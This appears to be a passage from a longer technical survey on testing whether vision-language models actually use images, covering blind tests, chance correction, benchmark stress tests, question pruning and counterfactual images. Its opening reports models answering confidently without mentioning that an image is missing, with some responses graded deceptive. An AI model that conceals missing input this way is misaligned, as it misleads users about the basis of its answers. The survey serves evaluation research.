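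The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 34.3% for GPT-5.1 and 88.8% for GPT-5.2 when the prompt set strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", which leaves no room to mention that the image is missing. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over declining to answer. With more lenient rules, its rate fell to 54%.

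Format explains only part of the change, as OpenAI acknowledges. GPT-5.2's rate under lenient rules was still well above GPT-5.1's 34.1%, and stricter rules made almost no difference to GPT-5.1's rate. The increase from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret, because the figures come from separate reports and the test's setup or scoring may have changed between them.

GPT-5's rates of 9% on CharXiv and over 60% on Phantom-0 do not necessarily conflict, because the tests differ in several ways. CharXiv without images closely resembles OpenAI's training exercise. Its questions also tend to ask for details of a particular chart, which are hard to guess, whereas a question about a fracture has familiar answers. Phantom-0 counts every response without a caveat, while OpenAI's first report counts responses that a grader considers deceptive. The wording of the prompt could also explain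 the gap, and it is the only one of these possible causes with direct experimental support. A mirage rate therefore describes a model together with a set of questions, a prompt and a scoring rule.

These rates all come from 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to models of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates how often the model behaves deceptively on prompts representative of ordinary use, but its baseline safety evaluations do not include a missing-image test. GPT-5.2's reversal within a few months of GPT-5's release is a reason to repeat the test for each new model.

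### Correcting for chance

A mirage can still contain the right answer. To find out how often this happens on benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues ran four commercial models on six of them with and without images, and defined the *mirage score* as

mirage score = B / A,

where B is blind accuracy and A is accuracy with the images. The average for each model was about 70 to 80%, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%. The prompts for most of the benchmarks told the model that it had to select exactly one answer, so these runs measure what a model can get right when it may not decline. The prompts also named the benchmark, and this alone raised the models' accuracy significantly.

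Lucky guesses raise the mirage score. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. If a model scored 70% on these questions with the images and guessed at random without them, its mirage score would be 50/70, or 71%. This is within the reported range, although the model would have learned nothing from the text.

A simple correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses evenly among the options for the rest. If c is the chance of a lucky guess, its score S is

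S = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (S − c) / (1 − c).

Dividing the blind value of k by the value with images gives a corrected ratio:

corrected ratio = (B − c) / (A − c).

GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images (829 of 1,730) and 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is 47.9/76.0 = 0.63. Asadi and colleagues used four options per question, so chance accuracy, c, is 25%, and the corrected ratio is 22.9/51.0 = 0.45.

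Correcting for chance also reverses a comparison that is central to the paper. Asadi and colleagues write that blind accuracy was in every case greater than the accuracy the images added. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, blind accuracy was 47.9% and the images added 28.1 points. But guessing alone would score 25%, so the text adds 22.9 points above chance, which is less than the images add.

The paper lists enough counts to repeat the calculation for three models on three benchmarks. MicroVQA (questions about microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical questions) both have five options per question, so chance accuracy is 20%.

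| Benchmark | Model | With images (%) | Blind (%) | Mirage score | Corrected ratio | Blind gain over chance (points) | Gain from images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 22.9 | 28.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 24.6 | 18.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 19.6 | 36.4 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 23.8 | 17.7 |
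| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 24.9 | 18.6 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 12.1 | 36.7 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 29.2 | 16.7 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 17.9 | 39.9 |

After the correction, the images contribute more than the text in four of the nine cases. In two of them, Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA and on MedXpertQA-MM, the gain from the images is larger than the whole blind score, so the paper's claim fails there even without the correction. In the other five, the text still contributes more. The finding that many questions in these benchmarks can be answered without the images still holds, but in a weaker form.

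Gemini-3-Pro has the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without. It may use images better than the other two models, or it may have declined to answer more often when the images were missing. The counts do not separate refusals from wrong answers.

The correction is accurate only if its assumption about guessing is. If "yes" is correct for 60% of the questions in a test, a model that always answers "yes" scores 60%, and c should be at least that high. Madaan and colleagues' random condition measures this value instead of assuming it. Whether a score is "near chance" also depends on the number of options. Lan and colleagues use the phrase for all three of their main benchmarks. It fits the yes/no questions of POPE and MME, but A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions have four options, and the seven models scored 38 to 51% on them with a black image, well above the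 25% expected from random guessing.

Open-ended questions largely avoid the problem, since a model has no list to guess from. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) asked six open VLMs open-ended questions about 540 images from 21 public benchmarks. The models scored 40 to 69% on the original questions with the images and 5 to 9% without. In *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?*, the text-only model scored 46.2% on MMMU but 1.0% on ChartQA, where most answers are numbers or labels in a chart.

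These results suggest that a large part of the high blind scores comes from the answer options. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the format, because the questions and models also differ, and Singla and colleagues ran no proprietary models without images. Asking the same models the same questions with and without options would show how much the format contributes.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

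In the blind runs described so far, the model isn't told that the image is missing. Benchmark designers looking for questions that don't need one often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess.

Asadi and colleagues compared the two approaches with GPT-5.1. In what they call guess mode, they also told the model that the image "has been removed for this question" and asked for its best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

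Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works differently when it behaves as though an image were present, and that it may then draw on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when it explicitly reasons from the question. The results fit this explanation, but there are simpler ones. The guess-mode prompt first tells the model to answer from the image and then says there isn't one, which could confuse it. The prompt also asks for a written reason, which could steer the model away from correct guesses that it can't justify. The experiment covers one model and one wording, and Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference.

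Whatever the explanation, a benchmark that passes a guess-mode check may still contain many questions that a model can answer without the image. An evaluator should run both versions of the check and treat a question as answerable from text if the model gets it right more often than chance in either.

### What a correct blind answer leaves open

A model that answers a question correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. Xie and Alanwar's six models would probably have a vision-blind gap close to zero on ordinary photographs of bananas, yet they usually named the colour shown when the objects were recoloured.

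For the same reason, a mirage score of 0.63 does not mean that GPT-5.1 ignored the image on 63% of the questions it got right. Text and image often point to the same answer, and either could have produced it. GPT-5.1 scored 28.1 points higher on MMMU-Pro with the images than without them. Apart from random variation between runs, the images must therefore have changed the result on at least about 28% of the questions, but the blind test does not give a maximum.

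Asadi and colleagues propose comparing the full range of a model's responses with and without images. They argue that if the responses do not shift when the image is removed, the model is by definition not basing its reasoning on the image. This goes too far, because a model that uses the image to tell the color of a yellow banana will give the same answer as one that never receives the image. Distinguishing the two requires changing what the image shows.

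Low blind accuracy is also easy to overinterpret, because it shows only that this model could not find the answers in the text. Another model might. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it outscored every VLM in their comparison on new questions from the same benchmark. Even a large gap between accuracy with and without the image does not show that a model used the right part of the picture.

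### Removing part of the image

Removing the image in stages gives a more detailed result than removing all of it. Lan and colleagues randomly deleted some of the image tokens, the converted patches that the language model receives, after the encoder and connector had produced them. They then asked the POPE questions again. With 75% of the tokens deleted, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. Two larger models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B, did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with all of them present.

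The set has 300 questions, so 3% is about nine answers, and the slight improvements are probably noise. The drop is still strikingly small. Language priors cannot be the main explanation, because the same models scored close to 50% with a black image. They needed some visual information, but a quarter of the tokens was enough.

One reason is that the tokens overlap in content. Patches exchange information inside the encoder, so the remaining tokens may carry information about the deleted parts of the picture, as Lan and colleagues point out. Another reason is that POPE asks only whether an object is present, which a coarse impression of the scene may be enough to answer. The result therefore doesn't mean that a model can do without most of its image tokens when it has to read small print or compare two similar shapes.

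To avoid the overlap, Lan and colleagues also blacked out three quarters of the photograph before it reached the encoder. Accuracy on POPE fell to between 76 and 81%, a much larger drop than from deleting three quarters of the tokens. This supports the idea that the remaining tokens had preserved information about the deleted ones. The two tests are not exactly equivalent, however, because random deletion leaves tokens from all over the picture, while the black area always covered the same three quarters.

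They then covered only the object the question asked about, in photographs that contained it. Blacking out the object's exact pixels reduced the share of "yes" answers from 93–99% to 67–94%, depending on the model. Covering the whole rectangle around it reduced the share further, to 44–84%. Lan and colleagues conclude that the surrounding scene can be enough to keep a model answering "yes".

Part of the effect may come from the masking itself. A black patch in the exact shape of a baseball glove still shows the glove's outline, and even a black rectangle at the end of a player's arm could have a glove behind it. Replacing the object with an unrelated one is a fairer test because the picture then shows what is there instead. Six models still answered "yes" for 27 to 63% of these edited pictures, so context or expectation does seem to affect the answers.

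An answer can also stay the same while the evidence for it weakens. Lan and colleagues measured this with the decision margin,

Δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word as the start of its answer. The answer changes from "yes" to "no" only when Δ falls below zero. For 149 photographs that contained the object, the average margin was 4.56, which corresponds to odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of "yes". With the object's pixels blacked out, it was 2.20, or about 9 to 1. With the rectangle covered it was 1.14, or about 3 to 1, and with a black image it was close to zero. Accuracy would register only the cases that crossed zero, so the margin is the more sensitive measure wherever an evaluator has access to a model's probabilities.

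A test can also start with no image and add information step by step. *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* gave its text-only model various written descriptions of each picture. A general caption, written by a VLM that was not given the question, raised the score on MMMU from 46.2% to 55.4% and on ChartQA from 1.0% to 21.0%. When the VLM was given the question first, the ChartQA score reached 29.0%. The ChartQA sample had only about 100 questions, so the difference between the two kinds of caption could be chance, but the increase from 1.0% is far too large for that. A low score with captions is harder to interpret, because the captioning model may have missed the detail the question was about.

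## Finding benchmark questions that text alone can answer

A model can score badly without images simply because it hasn't been trained on the patterns in a benchmark's questions. VSI-Bench, for example, is a set of 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes. LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, scored 25.9% on it without the videos, while always giving the most common answer to each type of question scores 34.0%. The model did worse because it hadn't learned which answers were common. An ordinary blind test would therefore make VSI-Bench look hard to answer from text alone.

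Brown and colleagues found that "2" is the correct answer to over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions. CV-Bench includes questions about which object in a photograph is closer. Books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 such questions that involve them, and a bookcase is correct in none of its 42. A model couldn't infer these patterns from general knowledge, but it could learn them from a few hundred examples.

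### The test-set stress test

Brown and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers train a text-only model on the test set itself before releasing it. Their test-set stress test works as follows:

1. Split the questions at random into five equal groups, called folds.
2. Train a language model on the questions, answer options and correct answers of four folds, without any images.
3. Score the model on the fifth fold, which it has not trained on.
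4. Repeat until every fold has been the held-out one.
5. Compare the result with the same model's score before training.

They used Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, and trained only a small set of added weights. The whole procedure took about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one H200 GPU. Each question x gets a bias score, s(x). For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the trained model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is a score that gives partial credit for close answers. A high s(x) means a model could probably answer the question without the image.

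The benchmark's score is the average of s(x) over all questions. Subtracting the untrained model's average gives the gain, which is the part of the score that comes from what the model learned from the test set rather than what it already knew. The table gives the averages as percentages, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
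| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MM-Star | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

MM-Star is the most useful comparison because its designers had already removed questions that language models could answer without images. The untrained model scored about the same on MM-Star (24.2%) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%), so in an ordinary blind test the two would seem equally hard to answer from text alone. Training raised the score by 5.4 points on MM-Star and by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions.

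MMMU has the opposite problem. A model trained on its text learned almost nothing, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. GPT-4o probably relied mostly on general knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model may lack. Evaluators therefore need both an ordinary blind test with a strong model and a stress test with a model trained on the benchmark's text.

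Small gains are hard to interpret. The gain on MMMU was −0.7 points when Brown and colleagues averaged probabilities, but 5.4 points when they counted how often the model's top choice was correct. The gain on CV-Bench varied between about 13 and 18 points when they repeated the training or changed the folds. In this setting, a gain of four or five points is weak evidence of a shortcut, but the gains on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench are too large to dismiss.

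Several questions can also be about the same scene. If they are split between the training folds and the held-out fold, the model can learn facts about the scene in training and use them to answer the held-out questions. Keeping all questions about a scene in the same fold reduced the gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of the gain comes from patterns that hold across scenes.

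### Which cues the answers follow

A designer can't tell what to fix from the language model's score alone, so Brown and colleagues built a second version with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Instead of raw text, it uses features the designer specifies, such as an object's name, its average size in the training folds, or how often it is the correct answer. It trains in seconds on an ordinary processor and shows how much each feature contributes to its predictions.

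On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, the average size of that kind of object accounted for 97% of the total feature importance. The forest scored 61.4% on these questions, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer. The dishwashers in the benchmark average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model hardly needs to see a particular dishwasher to estimate its size. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, which makes a guess from the category much less reliable. A benchmark designer could drop the dishwasher questions or look for dishwashers of more unusual sizes.

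Such features can easily leak the answer. For example, one might record how often a question's correct answer was also correct elsewhere in the benchmark. Calculating this for a held-out question requires knowing its answer, so the forest would receive the answer indirectly. To catch this, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the held-out answers and checking that no feature changes.

The two versions often flag different questions. In one comparison, the language model selected 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal and the forest selected 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists. Two random lists of these sizes would share about 39. One version ranked questions by gain over the untrained model and the other by the bias score itself, which may explain part of the disagreement. Replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B also changed about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions. The stress test is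 therefore better at showing that a benchmark has a problem than at identifying which questions to remove.

### Whether models learn these patterns in practice

The stress test involves training a model on answers from the test set, which an honest developer would never do. But developers often train on questions produced in the same way as the test questions. To measure the effect of doing so, Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other scenes and trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them.

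The model's score rose by 20.4 points with the videos, from 36.7% to 57.1%, and by 18.8 points without them, from 25.9% to 44.7%. A developer who reported only the score with videos could present the gain as a large improvement in spatial understanding, even though the model improved almost as much using the text alone.

The trained model may still have learned some spatial skills that lead to the same answers as the text patterns. But the vision-blind gap grew by only 1.6 points, so the benchmark provides little evidence of such skills.

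### Removing the questions

Once each question has a bias score, a benchmark designer can delete the questions with the highest scores. Brown and colleagues' *iterative bias pruning* does this in batches, rerunning the stress test on the rest after each batch. It stops when it has removed a set number of questions or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold. Rerunning the test matters because each removal changes the patterns in the remaining questions. If a designer deletes most of the counting questions whose answer is "2", for example, "3" may become the best guess.

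Deleting questions changes a benchmark's scores even when the questions are chosen at random, so Brown and colleagues compared each method with random removal of the same number of questions. They used the LLaVA-Video-7B model they had trained on the 10,000 questions. The model's vision-blind gap on the full benchmark was 12.4 points. Removing 19.5% of the questions by iterative pruning left the gap at 12.4. Removing 54%, with separate rankings for each type of question, widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.2 to 12.4.

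Filters written by hand for each type of question did better. They widened the gap to 16.7 points and removed 54% of the questions. Brown and colleagues released the remaining questions as VSI-Bench-Debiased. On this version, the trained model's blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and its score with the videos fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. The filters target the same answer patterns that the model had learned, so a drop in the blind score is expected. The smaller drop with the videos is more informative because it suggests that the videos supplied some of the answers that the text no longer could.

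The benefit depends on the model. The gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning. Of the seven models tested, three saw it widen by less than a point and one saw it shrink slightly. The two models with the largest increases also had the highest blind scores on the original benchmark; blind scores had little room to fall in models that had not learned the patterns.

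Pruning also changed what the benchmark measures. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on the pruned version, so it may contain new patterns. They advise against using it as a direct replacement for the original.

### A text-only model that outscored radiology residents

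ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, is a more extreme case. In *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the medical VLM MedGemma scored 83.84% on a sample of 200 cases, compared with 77.27% for the best of three radiology residents. They described this as the first time AI had consistently outperformed human experts at interpreting chest X-rays.

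The text-only model mentioned earlier, trained by Asadi and colleagues, outscored the VLMs on ReXVQA. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the images removed. On held-out test questions, it also beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

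A likely explanation is how Pal and colleagues made the questions. They gave GPT-4o the written X-ray reports, without the images, and had it write each question with one correct and three incorrect options. A language model may phrase true findings differently from invented ones, and some findings are common enough to be a good guess. Radiologists reviewed samples for clinical quality, factual correctness and agreement with the image, but a question can pass these checks and still be answerable from the text alone.

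A text-only model trained on enough ReXVQA questions can outscore the residents without seeing any X-rays, so a high score on the benchmark cannot establish skill at reading them. This result doesn't show that MedGemma ignores the images. The comparison with the residents is also not quite fair because, unlike the model, they had not studied 100,000 similar questions with answers.

Asadi and colleagues tested the model on both the public and private test sets of ReXVQA. Keeping questions private prevents a model from memorising them, but the same process produced both sets, so they are likely to share the same patterns.

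### Removing every question that a model answers blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a simpler repair, B-Clean, which needs no training. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The evaluator then deletes every question that any model answered correctly and compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. An optional step trains a text-only model to find more questions to delete, but Asadi and colleagues left it out, so their results don't cover patterns that a model could learn with training.

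B-Clean, run with GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. Much of this could be due to lucky guesses. With four options, a random guesser is wrong three quarters of the time, so three independent guessers are all wrong on (3/4)³ = 42% of the questions. The filter would remove the other 58% even if the text contained no clues. With five options, it would remove 1 − (4/5)³ = 49%.

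| Benchmark | Options | Removed | Removed by luck if all three guess | GPT-5.1 on the rest | Gemini-2.5-Pro on the rest | Gemini-3-Pro on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 75.3% | 58% | 67.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 74.3% | 49% | 41.1% | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 77.0% | 49% | 15.4% | 22.1% | 23.2% |

The models did not guess at random on every question, so luck accounts for less than these percentages suggest. A rough estimate can assume that the text reveals some answers to at least one model and that all three models guess independently on the rest. The 428 surviving MMMU-Pro questions would then be 42% of about 1,014 guessed questions, and luck would account for about 590 of the 1,302 questions removed. The same calculation gives about 490 of 1,486 for MedXpertQA-MM and 230 of 802 for MicroVQA.

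B-Clean also changes how to read scores on the remaining questions, because some models should now score below random guessing. A model that ignores images and always gives the same answer to the same text would score zero, since the filter has deleted every question it gets right. A model that uses the image for some questions and relies on the text for others would get those others wrong, because its text-only answer is wrong on every remaining question.

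This selection effect may explain why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. The evidence that it does worse than chance is weak, because the score is based on 240 questions, of which it got 37 right, and random guessing would score this low about one time in twenty. The remaining questions may also be harder in general. On the 802 questions that the filter removed, GPT-5.1 got about 75% right with the images. The 15.4% score doesn't show that the model gets nothing from microscope images.

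*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect more clearly in a medical benchmark. It selected 1,000 questions from three existing datasets, partly by how much the answers depended on the image. Text-only accuracy on these questions was 5.21%, although guessing would earn about 20% on most of them. A score this low suggests that the selection favoured questions whose text points models to a wrong answer, unless the models often declined to answer. Scoring below chance is not evidence that the questions are cleaner than they would be if models scored at chance.

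Asadi and colleagues report that the models' rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks and take this as a sign that text had inflated the original rankings. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places. After cleaning, they were 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro (about five questions) and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM (about ten), so chance could easily have produced both changes. Gemini-3-Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

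The MMMU-Pro scores are better evidence. All three models got 67 to 73% of the surviving questions right with the images, after failing on all of them without the images. Lucky guesses could explain some of this, but guessing alone would get only about 25% right, so the models must have used the images to answer many of the questions.

### Reducing the role of luck

Other benchmark designers require more evidence before they delete a question. *MMGist* (2026) averages the text-only accuracy of five models and removes a multiple-choice question only if the average is above 50%, and a yes/no question only if it is above 80%. This filter still removed 40.7% of the original pool. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), an audit of questions about traffic videos, tests a filter called LLM-Inspector that discards a question if at least two of four language models answer it correctly. *CaptionQA*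 (2025) asks one model each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and removes the question if accuracy is slightly above chance.

The binomial distribution gives the share of four-option questions that each rule would remove if the models only guessed. The calculation assumes independent guesses and, except for *CaptionQA*, one answer per model.

| Filter | Rule for removing a question | Removed by luck |
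|---|---|---|
| B-Clean | At least one of three models is right | 58% |
| *CaptionQA* | One model is right in at least three of ten attempts | 47% |
| LLM-Inspector | At least two of four models are right | 26% |
| *MMGist* | At least three of five models are right | 10% |

The figure for *CaptionQA* is based on taking "slightly above chance" to mean three correct answers out of ten. Repeating a question helps little when the threshold is that low. Shuffling the options prevents a model from succeeding just because it prefers the first one, but a model that prefers a particular answer for a bad reason may still be right all ten times if that answer happens to be correct.

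A stricter rule has a drawback too, because it keeps questions that only one model can answer from the text. *DatBench* (2026) runs 27 models without images and sets higher removal thresholds for multiple-choice questions to allow for guessing. With so many models, an evaluator can distinguish a question that many answer correctly from one that a single model got right by chance.

Repeating the blind test is especially useful for open-ended questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6-astra on 522 questions about what an image or video implies, such as why a person stops running after a bus. Without the images and videos, the model answered about 34 questions (6.6%) correctly per attempt, but only four correctly on all three attempts. A filter based on one attempt would have removed about 30 questions that the model could not reliably answer from the text.

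An evaluator can check the effect of any filtering rule by testing a model that wasn't used in the filtering. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* reserves LLaVA-OneVision for this purpose. Rerunning the blind test on the remaining questions also gives the right baseline for scores with images.

### Pruning, rewriting, pairing and secrecy

Pruning takes little effort but shrinks the benchmark, and other models may still answer questions that the models used for filtering could not answer from text alone. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that text-only models answered correctly, yet GPT-5.1 still got almost half of the remaining questions right without images.

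Rewriting the answer options can remove a clue while keeping the question. Wang and colleagues looked for medical questions whose correct option was longer or more specific than the others, a familiar flaw in exams. They used GPT-5.4 to propose small changes to the options without changing the image, question or correct answer. Across 306 such questions, the changes lowered average accuracy by 6.58 points. Similar edits to implausibly absolute options, such as those containing "always" or "never", lowered it by 3.50 points on 101 questions.

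The rewritten options might have made the questions harder, so Wang and colleagues checked which wrong answers the models chose. After the edits for length, models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. This fits the idea that models had been using length to rule out the shorter options, although the new wording could also have made those options more plausible in other ways. Rewriting removes only the clues that researchers have identified, and it sometimes introduces errors. Human reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits medically valid.

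Balanced pairs, as in VQA v2, match one question with two pictures that have different answers. A text-only model that always gives the same answer to the same question can get at most half of these right, however much it has trained, so nobody has to find the clue in the text. The limit also applies to multiple-choice questions, as long as both pictures have the same options. Finding the second picture is especially hard for medical images, because a designer can't request a scan of the same patient with a different disease.

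Asadi and colleagues favour private or regularly updated benchmarks because public questions eventually enter training data. Secrecy protects against memorised answers, which none of the other repairs can guarantee. But the ReXVQA result suggests that secrecy gives little protection when developers can train on public questions made by the same process. A private test set therefore needs a stress test before use as much as a public one does, and its owners have to run it themselves.

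## Changing the image so that the expected answer is wrong

Even in a benchmark without text clues, the usual answer may match the picture. A *counterfactual image* is a picture edited to make the usual answer wrong, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg. The model can then answer correctly only by using the picture.

The test has six steps:

1. Choose a fact with a strong usual answer, such as the number of legs on a dog.
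2. Confirm that the model knows this fact.
3. Edit the relevant detail and leave the rest of the picture alone.
4. Have people check every edited picture.
5. Ask about the detail in neutral words.
6. Record separately how often the model gives the right answer and how often it gives the usual one.

### Making the images and wording the question

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) checked models' knowledge by showing them the unedited pictures and asking them to name the subject and count its parts. A model could pass by counting, without knowing the usual number, so it helps to also ask, for example, how many legs a dog normally has.

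Editing images in this way is difficult because image generators tend to draw the familiar version of an object. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 510 of 936 generated pictures (54.5%) were usable after checking. The rate was 88.9% for changes of colour but 36.4% for changes of number. Some of the rejected pictures were ambiguous or of poor quality, so this tendency doesn't explain all the failures. For flags, chess pieces and game boards, Vo and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing the pictures with code.

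Edited pictures may also differ from ordinary photographs in texture or lighting, and a model could do worse on them for that reason alone. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* controls for this by passing ordinary pictures through the same image generator without changing the answer, so that both sets have the same generated look.

The question should be worded neutrally, without hinting at the usual answer. Vo and colleagues, for example, ask "How many legs does this animal have?" without naming the species. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) deliberately remind the model of the usual answer before asking. With these prompts, GPT-5's average accuracy was 78.3% on original pictures and 46.7% on edited ones. That result combines reliance on the prior with susceptibility to a reminder, so misleading prompts need a separate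 test.

The question must also have a clear answer. ViLP, an earlier benchmark with 600 counterfactual images, includes a picture of a horse with humps and asks which animal in the image stores fat in its humps. One version of ViLP also adds a distracting fact to the prompt. Vo and colleagues object that a horse with humps is arguably no longer a horse. The best model in their comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 70.0% on ViLP, but a wrong answer could reflect a disagreement about what to call the animal.

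The question should also be clearly about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues ensure this by asking what colour the strawberry is "here". Without such a cue, "How many legs does this dog have?" could be about the real dog, and someone who suspects the photograph was edited might reasonably answer "four".

### Why accuracy is not enough

An answer to a counterfactual question can match the picture, the usual answer, or neither. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the picture, and the *bias rate* is the share that match the usual answer. The table gives both for several of Vo and colleagues' experiments, and the remaining answers are other errors.

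| Models and condition | Accuracy | Bias rate | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, seven tasks | 17.1% | 75.7% | 7.3% |
| Same, with backgrounds removed | 38.1% | 35.1% | 26.7% |
| o4-mini, animals only | 0.2% | 97.3% | 2.6% |
| Same, with examples and a hint | 8.3% | 13.0% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4.1, animals only | 9.5% | 79.7% | 10.8% |
| Same, with examples and a hint | 60.8% | 30.4% | 8.8% |

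The results for OpenAI's o4-mini show most clearly why both measures matter. The researchers gave it two labelled examples, one animal with four legs and one with five, and a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. Its bias rate fell by 84 points, but its accuracy rose by only 8. The fall in bias rate shows that the model had stopped giving the usual answer, while the small rise in accuracy shows that it still could not count the legs and got most answers wrong.

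GPT-4.1 seems to have benefited much more, but it may have just copied "five" from the example. Of the 91 animals in the test, 68 had five legs, so a model that did this would score 75%. Evaluators who give examples should vary the edited number.

The bias rate can also mislead when the edit changes a count by one. A model that miscounts five legs as four gives the same answer as a model that gives the usual number without counting. Asking for the same count on an unfamiliar object with no usual number of parts helps control for this. Larger edits also help, because a random miscount is then less likely to match the usual number.

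### VLMBias

Vo and colleagues' benchmark, VLMBias, covers animals, car and shoe logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the counterfactual pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual answer.

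The models did worst on animals with an extra leg (2.12% accuracy) and on game boards with a row or column added or missing (2.26%). Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions about all the subjects, such as whether a five-legged animal was "an animal with 4 legs", and accuracy on the edited pictures was only 25.11%. Repeating the questions would not have exposed many of these errors, because o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer to a question about 93% of the time over five runs.

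The two overall averages slightly understate the problem. For the optical illusions, Vo and colleagues pooled original and modified pictures, and a model that always gives the textbook answer is right on the originals. Accuracy on the modified illusions alone was 23.74%. Leaving out the original illusions lowers the overall accuracy to about 13% and raises the overall bias rate to about 80%.

Some of the failures may come from details that are hard to see rather than from priors. Accuracy was 0.44% on car logos and 17.57% on shoe logos, and Vo and colleagues point out that a logo takes up much less of the picture on a car than on a shoe. But Moondream-2B, a small model trained to mark each object it counts, got 74.36% of the animal questions right, so the extra legs were not too hard for every model to detect.

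Removing the backgrounds raised average accuracy by 21.09 points. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the models to give the usual answer. The 40.58-point fall in the bias rate partly supports this, but only about half of that drop became correct answers, and the rest became other errors. Removing the background also leaves less to distract the models from the parts they have to count, which could have helped even without any change in the prior.

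Vo and colleagues later added two newer models. Grok 4 scored 17.71% and GPT-5 scored 30.72% on average. GPT-5 performed very unevenly, scoring 84.72% on chess pieces and 4.76% on animals.

### CounterCount

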